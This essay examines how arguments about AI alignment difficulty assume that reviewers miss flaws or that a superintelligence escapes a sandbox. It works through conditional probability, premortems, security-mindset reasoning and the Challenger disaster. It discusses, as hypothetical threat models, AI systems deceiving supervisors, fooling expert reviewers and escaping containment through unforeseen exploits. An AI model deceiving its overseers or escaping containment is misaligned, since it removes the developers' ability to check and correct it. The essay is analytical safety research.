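# How conditioning on expert failure distorts arguments about alignment difficulty

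## Arguments that assume the experts will fail

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Part of the difficulty is that nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure and run an algorithm that adjusts them as it processes trillions of words of text. The result works, but Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. Developers therefore rely on indirect checks. They test the system, other researchers review the method behind it, and engineers put safeguards around it in case both miss something.

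Much of the dispute about how hard alignment will be concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No superintelligence exists yet, so people on every side reason from suppositions. A common one is that the checks will fail, either because careful reviewers miss a flaw in the plan or because the AI gets past a safeguard in a way nobody foresaw. From there, it takes only a few more steps to infer disaster and conclude that alignment is very hard. The supposition may be reasonable, or it may already assume the whole conclusion, and it can be hard to tell which from the written argument.

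### A hidden flaw and an unforeseen exploit

A question on the internet forum LessWrong, *fake alignment solutions*, is an almost pure example of the pattern. The poster imagines that a research group, or some teenage hackers, find a complicated and oddly elegant way to get human values into a neural network. Well-known people in the field, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, study it for a very long time and find nothing wrong. Someone tries it on a weak AI, which immediately stops deceiving its supervisors and becomes nice and reasonable. The poster would still hesitate to use the method on a superintelligence, because it might contain a flaw too subtle for even the brightest humans to spot, in which case everyone would die anyway. The poster also roughly estimates that there are dozens of fake alignment solutions for every true one.

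In the replies to the story, one commenter, apparently Wentworth himself, wrote that a superintelligence could devise a plan that fools Wentworth, but that it was "harder to say" whether such a plan would turn up early in an ordinary search, with nobody trying to fool anyone. Another commenter asked where the "dozens" came from, and how anyone could estimate the number of flaws that, by assumption, no human notices.

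The other example concerns a safeguard. Suppose engineers confine a superintelligence to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with very few channels to the outside, and block every way out that they can think of. The AI still gets out, using an exploit (a way to make a system do what its designers meant to prevent). The engineers could not have thought of this exploit because it depends on facts about physics or human psychology that they do not know.

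Yudkowsky's entry *strong uncontainability*, from the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains how this could happen with a historical example. Someone from the 10th century, asked how people a thousand years later might cool a house, could give clever answers, such as building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They could not come up with an air conditioner, however hard they thought, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody in the 10th century knew. Even if they were shown the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect a cold room. A companion Arbital entry, *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds the condition that the observer sees only a sketch and nobody switches the machine on.

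Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it has strategies that we would not expect to work even after hearing them in full, unless someone also told us the missing background facts. The sandbox story goes further than his entry does. He notes that no agent can have such a strategy within the rules of tic-tac-toe. For a well-built sandbox with no rich output channels, he leaves open whether the highest reasonable probability of real containment is more like 20% or 80%.

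### Conditionals, conditional probability and likelihood ratios

Both stories reduce to the claim that if the experts miss the flaw, or the AI finds an exploit, disaster follows. We call this the expert-failure conditional. Someone can fully accept it and still have no view on how often the "if" part comes true. Two ideas from probability help with that question, and a hall light can illustrate both.

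A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose a flatmate leaves the hall light on nine evenings in ten when at home, and three in ten when out. The probability that the light is on, given that the flatmate is home, is 90%. This differs from the probability that the flatmate is home. The 90% would still be correct if the flatmate were abroad for the whole month.

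Now you come up the street and see the light on. How much should that move you towards thinking that the flatmate is in? The likelihood ratio answers this. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

You apply the ratio by multiplying your prior odds by it. If your odds were 1 to 1 (50%), seeing the light raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If they were 1 to 9 (10%), it raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. But if the light runs on a timer and comes on every evening regardless of who is home, the ratio is 1, and seeing the light should not change your odds.

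In the story of the hidden flaw, the claim is that the plan is sound, and the observation is a clean review, meaning one that reports no error that would make the plan fail at its main purpose. How much a clean review should reassure anyone depends on how often sound plans get one and how often fatally flawed plans do. The poster gives neither rate, and instead picks a single case in which a bad plan got a clean review and asks how worried to be about it.

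### Who argues this way, and who objects

The best-known users of the pattern are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, that developers must align an AI before it can kill them, and that the alignment must then hold under conditions in which nobody could thoroughly test it. Their work also contains arguments similar to both examples above. Kraus quotes their statement that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right, and reports their view that a superintelligence could discover strategies no human can currently anticipate.

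In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), alignment researcher Wentworth applies the pattern to the hope that AI systems will do alignment research for us. Wentworth compares the humans in that plan to a client who knows too little to notice that the expert's work is bad, and so never starts finding and fixing what goes wrong.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the start-up Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory is in practice unfalsifiable if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but no testable ones about earlier systems.

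People can raise this objection and still take seriously the chance that AI will soon surpass human experts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports on a November 2026 debate between Ege Erdil and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives a probability of around 20% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that this gap is not huge and that either probability calls for a serious plan. Patel lists as a separate crux how well future AIs will treat us, and how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. People whose forecasts of AI capability are fairly close can still disagree about how much today's evidence is worth.

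### The opposite assumption

Optimists have their own conditional, the expert-success conditional, which says that things go well if developers notice problems and repair them in time. Barnett and colleagues rely on something close to it. In their account, language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI deployed them, observed problems and patched them, much as engineers made cars and planes safer. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expect people to keep observing and correcting it throughout. Kraus describes a related hope, in which developers use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

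Both assumptions are common in public debate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. One pair they compare could serve as a portrait of the two conditionals. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reasons that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, in a game of cat and mouse, and that gradual development will keep the risks manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, replies in effect that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, and that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever made with zero bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. (The two never debated each other on the podcast. Koçak and colleagues matched up arguments from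 separate interviews.)

They then did the same across the whole debate on existential risk, which had 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral. For each pair of opposed arguments, they looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. About 40% of the roots were claims about what causes what, and another 26% were forecasts. Current facts made up 19% of the roots, although they were nearly 39% of the premises in the arguments, and values made up 11%. These percentages are uncertain because language models both extracted and sorted the arguments, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservations. The broad result still fits the LeCun and Yampolskiy exchange, where both men regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree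 about the present state of the technology.

Koçak and colleagues sum up the disagreement between the two camps as whether AI is an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, or a process whose failures exceed human foresight. People who start from the first view will find it natural to assume that developers catch each problem, while those who start from the second will find it just as natural to assume that developers miss the one that matters.

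Arguments that assume the experts will succeed therefore face the same tests as arguments that assume they will fail. Things will of course go well if developers fix every problem in time, so anyone who assumes this should explain how often developers do notice problems in time, what the evidence for that is, and what would change their mind.

### The question, and the steps towards an answer

When does assuming failure tell us something about how hard alignment is, and when does it only restate the conclusion?

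A commenter on *fake alignment solutions* noticed how easily a discussion about alignment can turn into one about how clever the reviewers are. If you point to a specific way the plan might be flawed, anyone can answer that Yudkowsky, Wentworth and the rest will probably think of that too, and would then withhold their approval. The scenario assumes that they approve, which rules out your flaw and the next one you think of. The commenter compared this to having to show how you would outplay Magnus Carlsen at chess.

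Correcting this distortion takes several steps, and their order matters because the later steps are hard to apply to an argument until the earlier ones are done.

1. Decide what the assumption is for. People assume failure in order to search for flaws, to set a safety requirement, or to forecast what will happen, and a forecast needs support that a search does not.
2. Separate the probability of failure from what would follow if failure happened.
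3. Measure how often careful reviewers miss serious flaws, using cases in which someone later found out the truth.
4. Adjust that figure. Authors may have selected or polished the work until it passed review, and several reviewers may share one blind spot.
5. Give the claim about exploits its own test, since a record of human reviewers missing human errors says little about what a superintelligence could find.
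6. Check whether any observation could count against the claim.
7. Rewrite the conditional so that evidence can change it.

A good argument to apply all seven to is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that alignment has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time a method must work on an AI that could cause irreversible catastrophe.

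## Deciding what the assumption is for: search, safety requirement or forecast

Someone who says "suppose the experts fail" as a forecast needs a probability to back it up. Someone searching for flaws uses the supposition only to imagine what could go wrong, and someone setting a safety requirement asks only that the design stay safe if a certain check fails. The wording can be the same in all three cases, so an argument can begin as a search or a requirement and end as a forecast without anyone noticing.

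### Supposing failure in order to find flaws

The premortem is a method for finding flaws in a plan before anyone carries it out. As Klein (2007) describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a team hears a briefing on the plan, and then the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally not mention for fear of being impolitic. They read these out one at a time, and the project manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

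One of Klein's examples is a project to give military air-campaign planners better algorithms. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to it, and the project went very well. The leader's announcement of failure was false, but nobody would hold that against the leader, because the announcement brought out the objection.

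Klein cites one experiment in support, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. Klein says this made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, shows that this overstates the result. The experimenters compared people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred with people who considered that it might occur. The first group gave about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were good.

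Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming. In Collins's account, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the rare and serious risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario, which is close to the task of finding hidden flaws in an alignment plan. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since there can have been at most 25 teams.

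Other experiments measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010) in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who considered how a university might respond to a security breach. But lower confidence is only an improvement if people were overconfident, and ratings of an imaginary plan cannot show whether they were. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tested a related remedy and failed to replicate a finding that students become less overconfident about an exam if they first list reasons why they might do badly.

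The largest of these projects, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), is also the least favorable to the premortem. It included three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. They also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did not affect whether people acted to improve their results. A reviewer who explains an imagined AI disaster by "an exploit that nobody could have foreseen" may also be blaming something outside the team's control, which could be the true explanation but gives the team nothing to fix.

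Researchers have started to give language models exercises of this kind. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked through structured checks for possible failures before it wrote a plan. Across 100 tasks, this reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures, which were rarer, fell by only 0.18 per plan from a baseline of 0.55. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt in which AI forecasters suppose that the consensus forecast on a question was badly wrong, once because it was too high and once because it was too low. The two suppositions cannot both be true, so they are clearly not meant as a prediction.

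Assuming that the experts will miss something needs no defence as a way to search for flaws. The search produces a list of candidate flaws, and somebody still has to check each one. Neither the length of the list nor its vividness measures how likely failure is, particularly since imagining an outcome can make it seem more probable.

### Requiring a design to survive the worst case

Cryptographers routinely assume the worst. In 1883 the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. An army can change a key much more easily than it can replace a method that all its operators have learned. Modern designers usually go further and assume that the attacker can intercept every message and choose some that the sender encrypts.

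A cryptographer who assumes such a strong attacker has not predicted a break. Most messages probably have no eavesdropper at all. The assumption is useful because it saves the designer from having to guess who is listening, and because a cipher that withstands the strongest attacker will withstand the weaker ones too. (Ciphers that experts have reviewed do sometimes break, but one has to look at the record to learn how often.)

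The habit of mind behind this is called the security mindset. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) illustrates it with a children's ant farm that came with a card to fill in so that the company could post you ants. A friend was surprised that you could get ants in the mail. Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you told it to.

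Yudkowsky took up the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It distinguishes imagining attacks and blocking each one, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, from a deeper skill of removing the assumptions on which safety depends. For example, an ordinary paranoid hides a file of passwords in a protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Someone with the security mindset does not want to assume that nobody will ever read the file, and so stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they type and compares the results, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in with what it contains.

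In the same piece, Yudkowsky applies this to AI. He had been discussing ways to track how fast an AI was improving, so that a breakthrough during the night would not leave it thinking for long unsupervised. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that it should not be anyone's job to guess. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, even if the improvement took only a millisecond. If the design meets this requirement, you do not need to forecast how fast AI systems will improve.

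Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail handle doubts more formally. They write a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They call a specific reason to doubt part of that argument a defeater. In the story of the fake alignment solution, the main evidence is that a weak AI stopped deceiving its supervisors. A defeater could attack this evidence (the test cannot detect careful deception), the inference from it (what works on a weak AI may not work on a superintelligence) or the claim itself (someone has caught an AI deceiving people after the treatment). The engineers record each defeater, then answer it, change the design or mark it as open.

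"The reviewers may have missed something" is a poor defeater because it applies equally to every safety case and no particular piece of evidence could answer it. "All the reviewers relied on the same test for deception" is much better, because the team can build a second test. Even a good defeater that stays open shows only that the case is incomplete, not how likely the system is to be unsafe.

People also work on bad scenarios because that is where their work would matter most. Suppose the probability of success, *p*, rises with alignment progress along an S-shaped logistic curve. A small amount of extra progress then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore raises *p* about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. A researcher who thinks things will probably go well can sensibly spend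 a whole career on the scenarios where they might not, so anyone who infers a gloomy forecast from that choice of topic will misread the researcher's views.

### How a requirement turns into a forecast

Imagine a lab that plans to confine a superintelligence in the sandbox described earlier. During a premortem, someone writes that the AI escaped by using an unknown physical effect, which is a perfectly reasonable thing to write in a premortem. The safety team then requires that there be no catastrophe even if the AI escapes, but it cannot find a design that meets this requirement. The team concludes in its final report that the AI will escape and cause a catastrophe, and that alignment is therefore extremely hard.

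The mistake is in the last step. The team has shown that its designs fail in conditions that it chose precisely because they were the worst. Write *s*(*x*) for the probability that a design stays safe in conditions *x*. Then

min *s*(*x*) ≤ average of *s*(*x*),

where the average weights each set of conditions by how likely it is. A good worst case guarantees a good average, but a bad worst case is compatible with almost any average. If there are 100 equally likely sets of conditions and the design is safe in 99 of them, the worst case is 0 and the average is 99%. If it is safe in only one of them, the worst case is still 0, and the average is 1%. To get a forecast, the team would have to say how likely the AI is to know of such an effect and to use it.

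One good reason to expect the worst case is that something is searching for it. In an example from the MIRI dialogue, a program that takes a kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. These are such a tiny share of the total that testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one anyway. Likewise, the rarity of working exploits is not very reassuring if an AI is trying to get out of a sandbox.

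This reasoning does not apply to the hidden flaw if nobody designed the plan to fool its reviewers. The forecast then depends on how common flaws are among the plans people come up with that pass review. Even for the sandbox, the forecast also assumes that the AI would try to get out and that an exploit is within its reach.

Yudkowsky also makes forecasts. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the dialogue, the security expert thinks a project that is lax about security is so unlikely to succeed that helping it make small improvements would not be worth her time. She may well be right, particularly if the system is so novel that its builders have to invent their own best practices. But her forecast has to be supported by facts about such projects and the people who run them, not by the advice to rely on few assumptions.

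In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), Schneier warns about the downside of worst-case thinking. He recalls a conference where the moderator asked a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios. Schneier's own was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios, because he thinks worst-case thinking causes a certain blindness.

How someone responds to the objection that the scenario is far-fetched shows how they are using the assumption. A person doing a premortem can agree and still keep the scenario on the list. An engineer setting a safety requirement can agree and say the design should survive it anyway. A forecaster has to disagree and explain why the scenario is likely.

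### Who has to prove what

The best reply to all this is that if extinction is at stake, the people who want to build the system should have to show that it is safe, and nobody else should have to forecast whether it will fail. Regulators similarly do not license a nuclear reactor just because its critics have failed to prove that it will melt down.

This seems right as a rule for what to do. Suppose a regulator will approve a system only if the probability of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. One adviser puts it at 1% and another at 60%. Both figures are far above that limit, so the regulator can refuse without working out which is closer to the truth, and the refusal is no evidence for either one over the other. The burden of proof settles what to do while people are uncertain, but it does not make failure any more probable.

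A safety requirement may not settle whether a regulator should approve a system if refusing is also dangerous, for example because a less careful developer would then build one first. The regulator would have to compare the probability of catastrophe if it approves with the probability if it refuses, which requires two forecasts.

An unmet burden of proof means that nobody has yet shown the system to be safe. Alignment may be hard in the sense that it is hard to verify, whether or not most attempts would turn out fine. An author who means this should write "hard to verify", since many readers will otherwise take the claim as a prediction of disaster.

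Optimists can accept the burden of proof too. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that it is always up to developers to show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, rather than up to others to show that something has changed since the previous system. His optimism rests on separate evidence, such as an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they would have found unaided. He cautions that the task was not hard for humans and the model was not superhuman, and that success in an easier setting does not guarantee success in a harder one. Leike and Yudkowsky could agree on what a developer must prove before switching on a superintelligence and still disagree widely about how likely it is to go wrong.

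## Separating the probability of failure from what follows failure

A forecaster who predicts disaster has to say both how likely the experts are to fail and what would happen if they did. Particle physicists faced the same problem when arguing that a disaster was unlikely. Some people feared that a new collider might destroy the Earth, and physicists replied with calculations that put the probability extremely low. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how far to trust such a figure when the people who calculated it can make mistakes.

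Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and P(X | A) for the probability of X given A. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The left product covers the case where the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, and the right product covers the case where the argument is flawed. In the example, the argument looks very solid, so it has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore contributes a risk of one in a million. That is nearly all of the total risk, which is a thousand times the report's own figure.

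A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss an influential safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the physicists calculated.

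The physicists reported P(X | A) and ignored the chance that they were wrong. People who argue from expert failure leave out the other half of the formula. Someone who says "if the reviewers missed a flaw, we all die" reports something like P(X | not A) and ignores how likely it is that the reviewers missed anything.

### Three probabilities instead of one

The story of the hidden flaw has three uncertain parts, and it helps to give each its own number. The numbers here are invented:

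- The plan has a serious flaw: 0.5.
- The review misses the flaw, if there is one: 0.3. This is the miss rate.
- Catastrophe follows, if developers go ahead with a flawed plan: 0.9.

The probability of a catastrophe by this route is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135. But someone who has just read a vivid account of how a superintelligence with subtly wrong values kills everyone will think the probability is 0.9. The account may fully justify the 0.9 in the calculation, but it contains no evidence about the other two numbers.

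A 13.5% chance of extinction would still be appalling, but the split matters because estimating each of the three numbers takes different evidence. The miss rate depends on the reviewers, and the 0.9 depends on what a misaligned AI could do and whether any other safeguard would stop it. The difficulty of alignment mostly affects the 0.5, since if alignment is hard, most plans for it will have a serious flaw. Anyone who starts with "suppose there is a flaw that the reviewers miss" has therefore assumed what the argument was meant to establish.

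The RHIC safety argument also shows why the last number needs care. The argument relied partly on cosmic rays having caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had escaped would be around to discuss it, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, and their new estimate put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Reviewers had missed a real flaw in an argument about the safety of the whole planet, but its conclusion held up. An argument for a plan can be flawed without the plan being seriously flawed, so someone who uses 0.9 for both probabilities will overestimate the danger.

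### What a clean review changes

The figure of 0.135 applies before anyone knows the result of the review. In the story, the review has already come back clean, which changes the calculation.

With the numbers above, 100 of 200 hypothetical plans, each in its own world, would have a serious flaw. The reviewers would catch 70 of these and miss 30. If they also pass all 100 sound plans, 130 plans get a clean review, and 30 of those are flawed. The probability of a serious flaw after a clean review is therefore 30 ÷ 130, or about 0.23, down from 0.5. With a miss rate of 0.7, the reviewers would miss 70 flawed plans, and the probability would be 70 ÷ 170, or about 0.41.

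Catastrophe follows in 27 of the 30 worlds where the reviewers missed the flaw. That is 13.5% of all 200 worlds, but about 21% of the 130 with clean reviews. The second figure is higher because it leaves out the 70 worlds where the reviewers caught the flaw and, on the assumptions so far, nobody went ahead with the plan.

The starting probability matters at least as much as the quality of the review. This table gives the probability of a serious flaw after a clean review:

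| Probability before the review | Miss rate 0.3 | Miss rate 0.7 | Miss rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The LessWrong poster who told the story of the fake alignment solution guessed that there are dozens of fake solutions for every true one. If there are 24, even reviewers with a miss rate of 0.3 leave odds of 7.2 to 1 that a plan they pass is fake, or about 88%. The poster was therefore right to hesitate if that guess is right, and the commenter who asked where it came from had identified the number that most affects the result. The poster also supposed that the flaw is too subtle for any human to spot. That sets the miss rate for such flaws to 1, so a clean review gives no information about whether a plan has one.

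Real reviewers also sometimes reject sound plans. If they reject one in five, only 80 of the 100 sound plans get a clean review, and the 0.23 rises to 0.27. A realistic miss rate has to come from records of actual reviews.

### How the conditional comes to stand for the whole

The simplest distortion is to report the conditional probability as the total. Someone argues that a superintelligence with a hidden flaw would almost certainly kill us, and two paragraphs later writes that superintelligence will almost certainly kill us. One way to catch this is to imagine that the reviewers become ten times better, so the miss rate falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and the total from 0.135 to 0.0135. If the author wouldn't need to change the argument, it was only about the conditional probability.

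A related mistake is to move from "any review could miss something" to "this review will miss something fatal". Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, exploded during a test in 2007. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said that his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed a simple balance of forces in the design and in four engineering reviews. The case shows that careful reviewers can miss a basic fault, but this fault was not fatal to the project. Engineers learned of it from a test, the collider started up the following year, and it was later used to find the Higgs boson.

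The slip is easy to make because it can be almost certain that some review will fail even when each one is unlikely to. If 1,000 plans each have a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw that the reviewers missed, at least one of them almost certainly does, but any given plan is still 99% likely not to.

People who stress how easily experts go wrong can forget that experts also made the argument for doom. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that a flaw in a report might just as well mean the risk is lower than reported. They replied that when a report gives an extremely low probability, almost any other figure would be higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up. By the same reasoning, they added, doubt about an argument for an extremely high probability pushes the estimate down.

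Suppose an argument gives a 99% probability of doom. You think it is 80% likely to be sound, and without it you would put the probability of doom at 30%. Your overall probability of doom is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.852. The chance of survival rises from 1% to almost 15%, which would make a large difference to anyone deciding whether alignment is worth working on. The correction is smaller if other arguments also point to doom, since the 30% would then be higher, and it hardly matters for estimates that were already moderate.

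Ord and colleagues apply the test to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that it is wrong and readers should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it is right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million. Writers who predict doom because humans cannot reliably judge alignment plans could usefully do the same calculation, since their prediction is also a human judgement about a machine that nobody has built.

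### Imagining an outcome can make it seem likelier

People also tend to hold on to the 0.9 because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, although their predictions of the team's record did not differ. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined event, but this had no further effect.

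*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an earlier experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still came to think the patient was more likely to do it.

Koehler (1991) reviewed many such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and argued that people do these tasks by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it and lower their confidence in the alternatives. Supposing that the reviewers miss the flaw is one such task, and supposing that the developers fix every problem in time is another, so optimists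 can talk themselves into their conclusion in the same way.

Imagining an outcome does not always make it seem more likely. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) had 187 students list personal goals. One group then repeatedly imagined achieving them, and this did not make success seem more likely. After a further ten minutes, they rated success about 0.3 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 6, than students who had spent the time searching for rotated letters. People know a lot about their own goals, so their estimates may be harder to change than a guess about an election.

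Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) argue in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* that how easily people can picture an event may also affect how likely they think it is. This makes the effect of imagining failure hard to predict in debates about superintelligence. A takeover with a plot and characters is easy to picture, but an exploit that no human could think of is not, and trying to imagine one might make it seem less likely.

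We therefore can't use these experiments to work out how much to subtract from an estimate of doom, but they are a reason to write down the probability that reviewers miss a flaw before telling the story in which they do. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman also tested a remedy, which was to have people explain two hypothetical outcomes instead of one. This made their judgements less biased, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible. Someone who has just explained how a fatal flaw gets past the reviewers could then explain how the reviewers instead find it late and delay the project by two years.

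### When experts find the flaw and managers overrule them

So far we have treated only the flaws that reviewers miss as dangerous. This can understate the risk, because people sometimes find a serious flaw and go ahead anyway.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's Space Shuttle, learned that it would be about 26°F (−3°C) when *Challenger* launched the next morning. They worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the problem to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. In the coldest launch until then, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past a seal and left the grease behind it as black as coal. Thiokol recommended against launching below that temperature.

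George Hardy, a NASA official on the conference call, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior manager told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

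The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the managers had gone against their own engineers to accommodate a major customer. The launch director and the most senior shuttle officials never heard about the objection. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove that the rocket was ready to fly, but that evening the company had tried to prove that the rocket would fail, and could not. This shifted the burden of proof to the people who saw the danger. The Commission also found that, long before that evening, managers at NASA and Thiokol had failed to see that the joint was faulty, later left it unrepaired, and eventually decided that the shuttle could fly with it.

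Adding this route to the earlier calculation takes one more number. Suppose that when reviewers do find a serious flaw, there is a 20% chance that someone overrules them. The extra risk is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.063,

which raises the total from 0.135 to 0.198. Now suppose better reviewers cut the miss rate in half, to 0.15. The risk from missed flaws halves to about 0.068, but the risk from overruled warnings grows to about 0.077, because there are now more warnings to overrule. The total falls only to 0.144.

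By this point, giving the existing reviewers the power to stop a launch would help more than finding cleverer ones. Someone who thinks experts fail only by not seeing problems will look for cleverer reviewers instead. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) similarly argues that hospital managers should not be able to override consultants on critical care.

Price also recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. By the formula above, a manager who believed the lower figure but gave the engineers a 1% chance of being right should have arrived at about one in 9,000, roughly eleven times the official figure. Price cautions that *Challenger* was an unusually clear case, since the engineers who gave the warning had designed the system themselves. In AI, prominent people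 take both sides, so it can be much harder to tell whether a developer who goes ahead has overruled the experts or sided with some of them.

### Making a disaster look unlikely by splitting it up

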